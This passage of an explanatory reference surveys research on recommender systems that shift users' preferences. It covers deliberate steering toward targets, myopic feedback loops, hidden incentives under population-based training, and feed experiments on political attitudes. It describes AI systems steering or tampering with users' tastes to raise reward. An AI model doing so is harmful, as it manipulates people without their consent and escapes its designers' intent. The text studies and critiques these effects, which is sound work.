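A platform can also steer users' preferences for reasons other than selling a product. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes steering users towards less popular items to spread exposure more evenly. Creators and sellers depend on exposure, and a few popular items usually get most of it. The usual remedy is to mix obscure items into the feed, but people who came for something else tend to ignore them. The alternative is to shift people's preferences towards those items before recommending them.

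Their system, HRL4PFG, works on two levels. The upper level chooses a target every few steps, a point in the same numerical space as the items, and earns more when users accept unpopular recommendations. The lower level picks the actual items. Its reward is the user's response plus a bonus for moving the user towards the target:

bonus = distance from preferences to target before the step − distance after it.

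This makes preference shift part of the reward, but the "preferences" in the formula are a summary of the user's most recent interactions. If the system shows an item close to the target, that item enters the summary and can move the summary closer to the target, even if the user feels the same as before.

The tests used two simulators built from Kuaishou data. With sessions of up to 30 recommendations, HRL4PFG's total reward was 30.0 in the first simulator, compared with 17.4 for the next-best method, and 10.0 in the second, compared with 6.2. Exposure was slightly more equal under HRL4PFG, though a small number of items still received nearly all of it. On the Gini index, where 0% means that all items get the same exposure and 100% means that one item gets everything, HRL4PFG scored 98.2% in the first simulator, compared with 99.0% for the best competing method, and 95.5% in the second,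 compared with 98.1%.

Xia and colleagues conclude that fairness didn't reduce satisfaction, but one rule of the simulators makes this conclusion much weaker. A session ends as soon as the system recommends three items in a row from the most popular fifth, so a system that avoids popular items collects rewards for longer. HRL4PFG also did best with limits from two to six items, but real viewers don't normally close an app because everything on it is popular. Xia and colleagues call for real-world studies.

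### The uses that proponents defend

Researchers tend to describe steering as useful. Xia and colleagues say it could relieve filter bubbles, in which people see only more of what they already like, and help place advertisements more effectively. Hou and colleagues say their work could help people explore new interests or achieve specific goals, and add that such strategies should fit users' interests and ethical standards. Their opening examples, a streaming service with an exclusive jazz catalogue to promote and a shop with a new line of accessories, are more commercial.

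Some of these uses are easy to defend, such as planning a path that could help someone who wants to get into jazz and doesn't know where to start. But ProRL takes its target from the platform, and HRL4PFG generates one to even out exposure. Neither reward includes a term for whether the user wants to reach the target. The closest is CTR, which measures only whether each step is acceptable, and acceptable steps also make a path hard to notice.

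In advertising, a recommender can learn to push users in the same direction that a platform might assign it. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a drinks company whose advertisements show people playing basketball. A recommender rewarded for engagement might learn to show someone posts about basketball until they become interested in the sport, and then show them the advertisement. A platform could produce the same sequence of posts on purpose by giving a system like ProRL the drink as its target.

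## How short-sighted rankers shift users anyway

A myopic ranker never gives up clicks today to get more later, so it doesn't plan to change anyone. It can still change people, because watching a video can alter someone's interests whether or not the ranker's score accounts for the change.

### Show, choose, change, retrain

The shift comes from a loop with four steps:

1. The ranker shows the videos with the highest predicted click rate.
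2. The user clicks on some of them.
3. What the user watches changes their interests a little.
4. Engineers retrain the ranker on the new clicks, which reflect the changed interests, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a user clicks on 52% of cooking videos and 48% of football videos. A myopic ranker with accurate estimates shows only cooking. Suppose also that each month the click rate for cooking closes a tenth of its gap to a ceiling of 80%, while the click rate for football, which the user no longer sees, falls by a tenth of its value.

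| Months | Click rate for cooking | Click rate for football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| 1 | 54.8% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 59.6% | 35.0% |
| 6 | 65.1% | 25.5% |
| 12 | 72.1% | 13.6% |

The difference has grown from four points to almost sixty, though no step involved looking ahead. Engineers who checked the ranker would find nothing wrong, since clicks rose from 52 to 72 per hundred videos shown. If a few chance clicks in the first week had put football ahead, the same loop would have led the user to prefer football.

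Planning would matter if football had a higher ceiling, say 95%. From the fourth month, a user who saw only football would then click more often than one who saw only cooking. Over six months or longer, football would bring more clicks in total, so a non-myopic ranker could start with football. The myopic ranker would stay with cooking, because it shows, and so strengthens, whichever preference is already stronger.

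### Interests that run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked when a loop like this keeps shifting a user's interests without limit. In their model, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, which is large and positive for an item they love and negative for one they dislike. Each time the system shows the item, μ changes by an amount that depends on its current value and on chance. They then worked out what happens to μ if the system keeps showing the item forever.

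They prove conditions for two kinds of degeneracy. Interest, μ, is "weakly degenerate" if its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit, even if it later comes back. This happens whenever there is a threshold above which μ always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Interest is "strongly degenerate" if it tends to plus or minus infinity. This result also requires that each change has a maximum size, and that μ rises on average by at least some fixed amount when it is high enough and falls on average by at least some fixed amount when it is low enough.

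The weak result holds in almost every case, even for an interest that tends to return to normal, because with unlimited time an unlikely enough run of chance events will push it past any level. The strong result is more informative about recommenders. Where it applies, a system can prevent the drift only by showing each item a limited number of times, which requires a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time. Without that limit, the choice of ranker affects only how fast the drift happens.

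A more accurate ranker tends to make users' interests drift faster. Jiang and colleagues argue that drift is fastest when the ranker knows the user's current interests perfectly and always shows the top-ranked items, provided that the interests that grow fastest eventually become the largest. Random recommendations also cause drift, but slowly. Adding some randomness to an accurate ranker usually slows the drift, though it can also speed it up by uncovering the items that hook the user most.

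They checked this in a simulation that shows the user five items at a time. Each item has its own step size, a random number between −0.01 and 0.01. Clicking an item adds its step to the user's interest, and ignoring it subtracts the step. With a step of 0.01 and an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by an average of about 0.005 each time the item is shown.

In this model, interests drifted fastest over 5,000 rounds under a ranker that planned ahead by picking the items with the largest steps, a strategy that also maximises long-run clicks. They also drifted under the myopic ranker with perfect knowledge, which was second fastest, followed by two standard learning algorithms and then random choice. Under every ranker except the random one, recommendations soon narrowed to about five items.

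Jiang and colleagues also state that interest in every item in the simulation becomes extreme, but this can't be right under their published rule. About half the items have a negative step, so clicking on one lowers interest in it, and that interest tends back towards zero.

The strong result assumes reinforcement and works out its consequences, so it doesn't apply to someone who is sick of football after the hundredth clip. The model also has a single user and treats items as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that this conflicts with collaborative filtering, which recommends to one person what similar people have liked.

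### Tastes that turn towards the catalogue

Dean and Morgenstern use a model in which items are related to one another. A user's preferences p and an item q are both lists of numbers, scaled so that only the mix of topics matters and not the overall strength. Their match p·q, calculated like the interest scores in the first section, runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the preferences change to

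p + η (p·q) q,

rescaled to the original length, where η sets how impressionable the user is. If the user likes the item, their taste turns towards it, and if they dislike it, their taste turns away.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a system keeps recommending one item, the user's taste converges to that item when the first match is positive, and to its exact opposite when it is negative. In their formula with η = 0.1, an initial match of 0.2 quickly rises to 0.47 after ten recommendations, 0.81 after twenty and 0.96 after thirty. An initial match of −0.2 falls to −0.81 after twenty.

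A recommender can therefore do very well while knowing almost nothing about the person, simply by repeating an item they like slightly. By this reference's calculation, a system that started from a match of 0.2 would score about 12 points less in total than one with a perfect match at every step, however long it ran. Starting with a better item reduces that loss but doesn't change the long-run average.

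If the ranker finds the best match for each user and keeps recommending it, people with somewhat different tastes all come to prefer the same nearby item. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It differs from polarisation, which appears in earlier models where everyone sees the same content and the population splits into two opposing groups. With personalised recommendations, tastes can settle at as many points as there are items, but users who settle at the same point lose the differences between them.

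Recommending the item closest to a user's original taste would still change that taste, unless the item matched it exactly. A suitable random mixture of items can keep the user's taste nearly unchanged if the catalogue is varied enough, because pulls in different directions cancel out. In Jiang and colleagues' model, however, random recommendations still lead to extremes, because items are independent and their effects can't cancel out.

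Dean and Morgenstern assume that users in their model never get bored, that their preferences change only in response to recommendations, and that ratings or watch time reveal what they want. They suggest relaxing the last two assumptions in future work, and note that boredom would work in the opposite direction, making repeated content less attractive.

### Retraining on simulated shoppers

Newer simulations start from real purchase or listening records, add simulated choices and retrain the recommender as they run. These recommenders don't plan ahead, so the studies show what the ordinary cycle of recommendation, choice and retraining can do by itself. But the studies mostly measure what people see or consume, which can become narrower even if what people want stays the same.

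*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates two years of shopping by 2,191 Amazon customers, with the recommender retrained every month. The adoption rate is the share of purchases made from the recommender's top 20 suggestions. Customers choose the rest from a mixture of popular items (40%), their own most frequent past purchases (40%) and things they have never bought (20%).

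At the end of the two years, individual customers' purchases were more diverse when the adoption rate was high. Depending on the algorithm, the average Gini index of a person's purchases was 11% to 35% lower at full adoption than at zero, which means the purchases were spread more evenly. But under most algorithms, purchases by the whole population became more concentrated on a few popular items.

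Four months later, the same group reached a different conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). This time they used a smaller set of Amazon customers and a set of music listeners, and followed each simulation month by month. Individual diversity fell throughout, at every adoption rate, and they describe the earlier gain as illusory.

Both findings can be true because the two papers make different comparisons. The first compares customers who follow recommendations with customers who don't, at the same date, while the second compares the same customers over time. Diversity also fell when nobody followed the recommender, so recommendations can't explain that part of the fall. A more likely cause is the rule that customers choosing for themselves often return to their own frequent purchases, which reinforces their favourites. In these simulations,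 people's choices narrow even without recommendations, and recommendations often leave them a little less narrow than they would have been. This difference was mild for the shoppers and much clearer for the music listeners.

The individual measure is also odd because it counts only items the person bought at least once. Someone who buys coffee ten times and tea ten times scores 0, which means perfectly diverse. Someone who buys coffee 17 times and tea, rice and soap once each scores 0.6, although they bought twice as many different things. Barlacchi and colleagues point out that for one algorithm on the music data, the apparent gain in diversity came from listeners spreading their attention over artists they already played.

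### Do generative recommenders narrow less?

Traditional rankers score each item separately. A generative recommender represents an item as a short sequence of codes, from coarse to fine, and produces a recommendation one code at a time, as a language model produces words. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two recommenders of each kind over 15 rounds of retraining. They used language models to simulate 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys. In each round, every simulated user received five items and had to pick one.

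The table gives two of their measures. Overlap is the number of items in both of two users' lists divided by the number in either, averaged over all pairs of users in the last round. Concentration is the Gini index of exposure across the catalogue, measured in the first and last rounds.

| Recommender | Type | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Concentration, toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 → 0.907 |
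| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 → 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 → 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 → 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this, but those for toys are mixed. On toys, OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four models, and both generative models spread exposure less evenly than the traditional ones throughout. Concentration rose less under the generative models, but partly because it had little room to rise. The variety of product categories in each user's list fell in most cases under all four models, and the main exception was OneRec on toys.

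The codes also show narrowing that is less visible in the item lists. On office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. The final codes, which separate similar products, stayed much more varied. By the last round, TIGER was recommending varied products from a few broad regions of the catalogue.

Yang and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated users against real behaviour, and they ran each configuration only once. Users had to choose something in every round, so a bored user could not leave or ignore the list, and the recommender always received another choice that it treated as interest.

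In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) are more worried about language models as recommenders. They split simulated film viewers into two groups by how the system represented them at the end, then traced those groups back to the start. The distance between the groups grew from 3.73 to 9.29 over five rounds under a recommender built on a language model, but showed little or no consistent growth under LightGCN, a conventional system. Grouping viewers by their final positions makes growing separation easier to find, but the same method found little of it under LightGCN. The distances describe the system's internal representation of viewers, and the study did not measure any viewer's taste.

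The two papers seem to disagree about language models, probably mainly because they treat user choice differently. Yang and colleagues' simulated users pick one item in five, so a preference based on their own history can limit how the system shifts them. In Park and colleagues' main experiment, users make no choices, and the program records every recommended film as watched. The recommender then trains increasingly on its own output. Park and colleagues describe this setup as a stress test rather than a realistic setting.

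Yang and colleagues count it as a harm when users' lists become alike, while Park and colleagues count it as a harm when groups of users move apart. A system that keeps people different could do well on Yang's measure and badly on Park's. The reverse could be true of LightGCN, which had the strongest homogenising effect in Barlacchi and colleagues' 2025 simulation.

### Hidden incentives

In all these simulations, any shift is a side effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed how a system built from myopic learners can still come to favour shifts that raise its performance.

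An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs. It can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. In a recommender, it can change who uses the service or what those people click on. Krueger and colleagues describe incentives to cause such shifts in three terms:

- an incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance;
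- it is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and otherwise it is hidden;
- it is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

If some users' clicks are easier to predict than others', a recommender judged on accuracy has an incentive to drive the unpredictable users away. Myopic training normally hides this incentive because the recommender isn't rewarded for affecting which users show up later, but a change in the training procedure can reveal it.

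They built two very simple tests of whether this happens. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just above 0.5 for one of them makes the current prediction worse but the next one easier, which lowers the average error to about 1.25 (this reference's own calculation).

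The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. A learner with γ = 0 should defect, so cooperation is a sign that the hidden incentive has been revealed.

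Ordinary myopic learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner remained myopic, and the measure of performance stayed the same. With large populations, however, the learners often failed, giving up present reward for higher reward later.

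One reason is that the outer loop selects over a longer period than any single learner optimizes for. A learner that happened to cooperate benefits in the next round, scores well at the end of the interval and gets copied. The other reason is that a learner's behaviour is correlated over time. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so selection credits its present behaviour with a reward that came from its past behaviour. This can happen even when selection follows every step.

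Misleading correlations can also cause non-myopic behaviour in a learner with no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 learned to cooperate most of the time. Krueger and colleagues had to choose the starting conditions carefully to get this result, and otherwise it always learned to defect, but the result shows that setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

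### Selecting among news recommenders

Krueger and colleagues then tested a news recommender, a small neural network trained to predict clicks, in a simulation much like the one Farquhar and colleagues later used. The simulation has ten types of user, who grow more interested in whatever they are shown and use the service more if they like what they see.

Users' interests and the user base shifted under ordinary training, as the rules ensured they would. Population-based training with 20 learners made predictions more accurate, changed the user base faster, and shifted interests sooner and further. Better predictions could explain part of the extra shift, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at the same accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training, and at low accuracy it caused less. It seems that only fairly good predictors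 could benefit from the incentive to shift users.

The pattern held only when the different types of user were about equally common at the start and the user base changed faster than people's interests did.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between separate copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward to improve one copy has moved to another by the time the improvement raises rewards, so a different learner benefits and selection no longer favours this behaviour. In the two simple tests, context swapping reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although with ten learners and selection after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. It also prevented the failures of Q-learning.

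In the news simulation, swapping learners between copies of the environment had no clear effect on the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because each copy develops its own audience, so a learner that arrives from another copy has learned to predict different people.

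### A/B tests as an outer loop

Large platforms rarely release a new ranker without an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions for some weeks. If the company keeps the version with the best retention and builds the next candidates from it, the process closely resembles population-based training. Even if every version is myopic, selecting between them this way rewards effects that take weeks to appear. Krueger and colleagues don't discuss A/B tests, so this comparison is an inference from how the two procedures work, not a finding about any platform.

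Suppose an A/B test compares two versions of a ranker that predict clicks equally well, but one happens to show slightly more of a topic that becomes a habit. Its users come back more often, so it wins, even though it has no term for future reward and nobody needs to know why they return. An ordinary A/B test also keeps each person on one version throughout, so a version benefits from the changes it causes in its own users. Context swapping is meant to break this link.

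Companies select in this way. For example, Pinterest's engineers adjusted their penalty on abandoned Pins after retention fell, though users' tastes may not have changed in that case.

Selection is probably much weaker on a platform than in the simulations. Krueger and colleagues' learners failed most often in large populations with frequent selection. A company, by contrast, tests a limited number of versions, engineers design most of them for a reason, and each test takes weeks. Random variation also hides small effects, though less on the largest platforms.

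Shorter tests would reduce the reward for slow changes in users but, like a short planning horizon, could miss slow harms. Moving people between versions every day would have a similar drawback, because the company could no longer tell which version had caused someone to stay or leave. Measuring both groups' interests before and after the test would show more directly whether the winning version had also changed what people wanted.

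## What experiments on real users have found

The YouTube and Spotify tests of long-term ranking measured what people did on the service. Other experiments have measured the ratings people give or the political attitudes they report. Few experiments have checked for lasting changes in people's tastes.

### How people learn to ignore advertisements

Some of the clearest measurements of slow change in users come from ads on Google's search page. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how the ads people have already seen make them click on ads less (ads blindness) or more (ads sightedness).

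An ordinary A/B test can't isolate the effect of user learning. If version B shows more ads than version A, the two groups click differently from the first day because they see different pages. Learning adds a small further difference that builds up over months, and a seasonal change or an update elsewhere in the system can easily hide it.

To test whether a recommender has changed how its users behave, an experiment can show one group version A and another group version B for a few months, then show both groups the same version. If the groups still click differently in this "post-period", the difference must come from what they saw before.

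A post-period gives no answer until the treatment is over, so the researchers added another group that also gets B but consists of different users every day. These users come from a large pool that normally gets A. Suppose that on day 90 they click on 3.0% of ads, while people who have had B all along click on 2.7%. Both groups are using the same version on the same day, so 90 days of B have lowered people's willingness to click by a tenth. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

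Google ran this comparison for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually to a new level. The change after t days roughly followed

final change × (1 − e^(−rt)),

with the same learning rate r for all ten. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on drove the change. Irrelevant ads and poor landing pages taught people to ignore ads, and good ones did the reverse.

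In response to these results, Google changed its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to include the long-term effect of showing each ad, and it later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The 2011 formula is therefore a non-myopic ranking rule on a live service. It ranks ads partly by how they change the user, which favours better ads. But engineers measured this effect and wrote it into the formula, so this isn't a case of an algorithm learning to change people for reward.

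The change in users was probably closer to a change in trust than in taste. Someone who has clicked on several useless ads stops looking at ads, whatever they want to buy. The post-period shows that such a change can outlast its cause, but not whether it continues after the researchers stop measuring.

Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, tested a change to video recommendations. A determinantal point process is a probability model that favours sets of good items that differ from one another. For two videos with quality scores q₁ and q₂ and a similarity s between 0 and 1, the weight of the pair is

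q₁² q₂² (1 − s²).

If two football clips each have a quality score of 1 and their similarity is 0.9, the model gives the pair a weight of 0.19. A football clip and a cooking clip with the same quality scores and a similarity of 0.2 get a weight of 0.96, so the model is about five times as likely to choose that pair. Reordering recommendations this way substantially increased short-term and long-term engagement on YouTube. Like the YouTube test of long-term ranking, this experiment doesn't show whether anyone's interests changed.

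### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some services display a predicted rating next to each item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how such predictions affect people's own ratings. In two of them, participants rated television programmes. Ratings tended to follow the displayed prediction, an effect known as anchoring.

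Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but sees a prediction of 4.5 and gives it 3.5. The measured error falls from 1.5 stars to 1, though the prediction is no better. The next version of the system then trains on the inflated rating.

These experiments measured preferences at the time of consumption. A viewer who gives an extra half star may have enjoyed the programme more, or may have taken the predicted rating they were shown as a hint about how to use the scale. Neither would necessarily affect what they choose to watch next week. The effect also requires people to see a prediction, and most social media feeds rank posts without showing one.

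### Experiments on political attitudes

The largest experiments on attitudes are about US politics. Many of them measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party, often relative to a person's feelings about their own. The usual measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

Researchers working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023)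 found that removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds reduced the political news they saw and their knowledge of the news. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* covers an experiment that removed political ads.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ranked posts lower in a user's feed if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Posts from neutral sources replaced most of them, and posts from sources with opposing politics increased only modestly.

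X has been easier to study from outside because it lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one feed or the other and paid them to use it in the summer of 2023. This produced two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and one that switched it off for people who had been using the ranked feed.

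Other researchers have used browser extensions to reorder a feed before it appears on the screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to score political posts on X for eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude and partisan hostility, such as support for political violence. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days, then for a week either moved hostile posts down or added more of them.

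Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, applied the same technique to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives:

- moving up posts that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion;
- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about either party;
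- replacing them with political posts that a language model expects both sides to value;
- adding news from 95 credible sources with varied politics.

The next table shows the effects on attitudes. A standard deviation (s.d.) is a measure of how much people's answers differ from one another.

| Study | People | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months | Chronological instead of ranked | None detected |
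| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | Facebook users | 3 months | No reshared posts | None detected |
| *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* | 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users | 6 weeks | No political ads | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 X users with a chronological feed | 7 weeks | Algorithm on | 0.12 s.d. more conservative on policy and current events |
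| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 X users with a ranked feed | 7 weeks | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 X users | 7 days | Hostile posts moved down | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 X users | 7 days | Hostile posts added | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to 6 months | Five alternative rankers | 0.027 s.d. less polarized |

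Switching on X's algorithm noticeably changed some opinions. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch. Affective polarization didn't change.

Stray and colleagues' result is an average over all five rankers. It includes a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, which the researchers compare to about two and a half years of the gap's long-run rise in the United States. Adding news had one of the largest effects (0.044 standard deviations), but it did not significantly improve people's knowledge of the news.

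Researchers have fewer results of this kind for YouTube. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reported in PNAS that short exposure to recommendations designed as a filter bubble had limited effects on polarization in their experiments. Stray and colleagues class these experiments as laboratory studies on simulated platforms, and warn that such studies may not predict what happens on a real platform.

### Why the results differ

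Duration alone doesn't explain the pattern, since a one-week experiment found an effect and several three-month ones didn't. What the researchers changed probably matters more. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all posts from like-minded sources, including holiday photos and recipes, and political content made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. If that share also held for the posts they removed, like-minded political posts fell by only about 1.2% of the feed. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile political posts that would have made up almost 10% of the feed. (Both figures are this reference's own estimates.)

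The platforms also differ. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, so changing the ranking there affects a lot of political content. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened, so their estimates may be too high for an average user.

In the experiment, the extension moved down about 85 hostile posts per person per day in one group and added only 11 in the other, but people's feelings changed by about the same amount in both. Many of the 85 may have been too far down the feed for anyone to reach, while the extension placed the 11 where people would probably see them. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true effect of moving hostile posts down could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees.

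Comparisons with a chronological feed are hard to interpret because it changes many things at once. It could reduce polarization by showing less incivility but increase it by showing more content from untrustworthy sources, leaving no visible overall effect. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed isn't a reasonable alternative, because people like it less and leave.

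The effect of switching feeds also seems to depend on which feed people start with. Participants on X who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Following an account puts its posts in the chronological feed too, so switching the algorithm off later doesn't remove them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why Meta's experiment found no change in attitudes. Its participants had already used a ranked feed and may have kept following the accounts it had led them to.

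Their data support part of this explanation. If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, opinions should have moved by about −0.12 s.d. The estimate was +0.017, with a plausible range of about −0.03 to 0.06 by this reference's calculation, so the two effects are clearly not equal and opposite. But people who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who accept the default. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, though they can't rule out that differences in personality explain it.

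Some of the disagreement may be due to sample size. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more, but not an effect four times as large as the average that Stray and colleagues found. A simple experiment needs about 21,500 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.027 s.d. A baseline survey that closely predicts later answers (a correlation of 0.8) reduces this to about 7,800 per group.

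Stray and colleagues' estimate may be too high, because their control group had fewer than 3,000 people and the result only just reached statistical significance. Such estimates are often too high. The effect was also one of ten main outcomes, and the study found no significant change in empathy or support for political violence. But the estimates for all five rankers are in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect with a different method, so a small real effect seems more likely than none.

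Piccardi and colleagues cite one earlier field experiment in which exposure to the other side's views reduced polarization and another in which it increased polarization. Kasirzadeh and Evans modeled only the increase in their simulated users.

### What happens after the feed changes back

In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues asked users how each tweet made them feel about their own political side and the other. Tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking made users feel better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets from the chronological feed did. Such feelings can fade after someone stops scrolling, so this doesn't show that users' general attitudes changed.

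The extension that Piccardi and colleagues used also placed short surveys in the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100. A survey the day after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. It still showed an effect on feelings towards the other party, of 2.1 degrees compared with 3.2 degrees in the feed surveys, but the researchers didn't survey people again.

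The other attitude experiments also don't show whether effects last after the altered feed ends. Nyhan and colleagues ran their final surveys while the altered feed was still in place. Stray and colleagues surveyed people months into the treatment and argue that the full effect should have appeared by then, because users adjust to a new algorithm in about three months. They also point out that a platform could keep such a ranker running forever. Persistence therefore matters less to someone who wants to reduce polarization, but measuring it is essential for learning whether a recommender has changed what a person wants. A post-period like Google's, in which both groups return to the same feed and keep answering surveys, would test this directly.

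The accounts people follow on X are the best evidence here of a persistent change. Gauthier and colleagues worked out what participants' chronological feeds would have shown at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had never switched.

However, people may follow an account without having a taste for it. Someone might follow an activist out of curiosity and never get around to unfollowing them. In the Markov decision process, the list of followed accounts is part of the state, so a recommender can increase its later rewards by changing that list even if the person's interests stay the same.

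None of these political experiments measured the kind of interests that most of the simulations model, such as how much someone likes cooking or football. The Facebook experiment provides weak, indirect evidence about whether exposure sustains such interests. People who saw fewer posts from like-minded sources for three months engaged more often with each one they did see. If exposure sustained their interest, seeing fewer posts might have lowered that rate. But people may also engage more with something when it becomes scarce, or the demoted posts may have been duller than the ones that remained.

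### Effects on a whole platform

An experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Participants still see posts written to rank well under the existing algorithm. Even a chronological feed contains those posts, so comparing it with a ranked feed misses any effect the ranking has on what people write.

Milli and colleagues argue that Meta's chronological-feed experiment could miss effects that reach both groups of users. An algorithm that rewards angry posts could make politicians and journalists angrier, and users in both groups would then see what they post. The experiment would find no difference between the groups even if the algorithm had changed everyone's attitudes.

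Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them. Less polarized users tend to share less polarizing posts, and creators would have a reason to write more constructively. The researchers also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. These reasons are sensible, but creators might instead learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards. Measuring the combined effect would require changing the feeds of whole communities whose members mostly read each other's posts, and comparing them with communities whose feeds stayed the same.

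### Detecting user tampering on a live platform

None of these experiments was designed to look for user tampering, and none detected it. They show that changing a feed can change people, but not that a ranker learned to change people to increase later reward.

On X, the algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who switched to it followed a larger number of conservative activists. Their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. A ranker that had learned to change its users to increase engagement could produce this pattern, but so could a myopic one. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so the algorithm may have promoted popular posts and changed users' opinions as a side effect. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the effects of a feed depend on its owner's preferences.

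Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings raised time on X by about 0.3 minutes a day, although they reduced it on Facebook and Reddit. If outsiders can increase time on X by reordering its posts, then X's own ranker wasn't maximising time, at least on desktop computers. It could still have learned to tamper with users to increase some other reward.

Data from browser extensions can't settle the question, however much researchers collect. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million posts and comments that people saw and 84 million likes, shares and other reactions, but such records don't include the posts the ranker rejected, the scores it gave them, or the reward it was trained to maximise.

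A direct test, as this reference would construct it from Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, has three stages:

1. Randomly vary how often people see a certain kind of item, and measure their preferences before the change, during it and in a post-period.
2. Check whether people whose preferences changed bring the system more reward afterwards.
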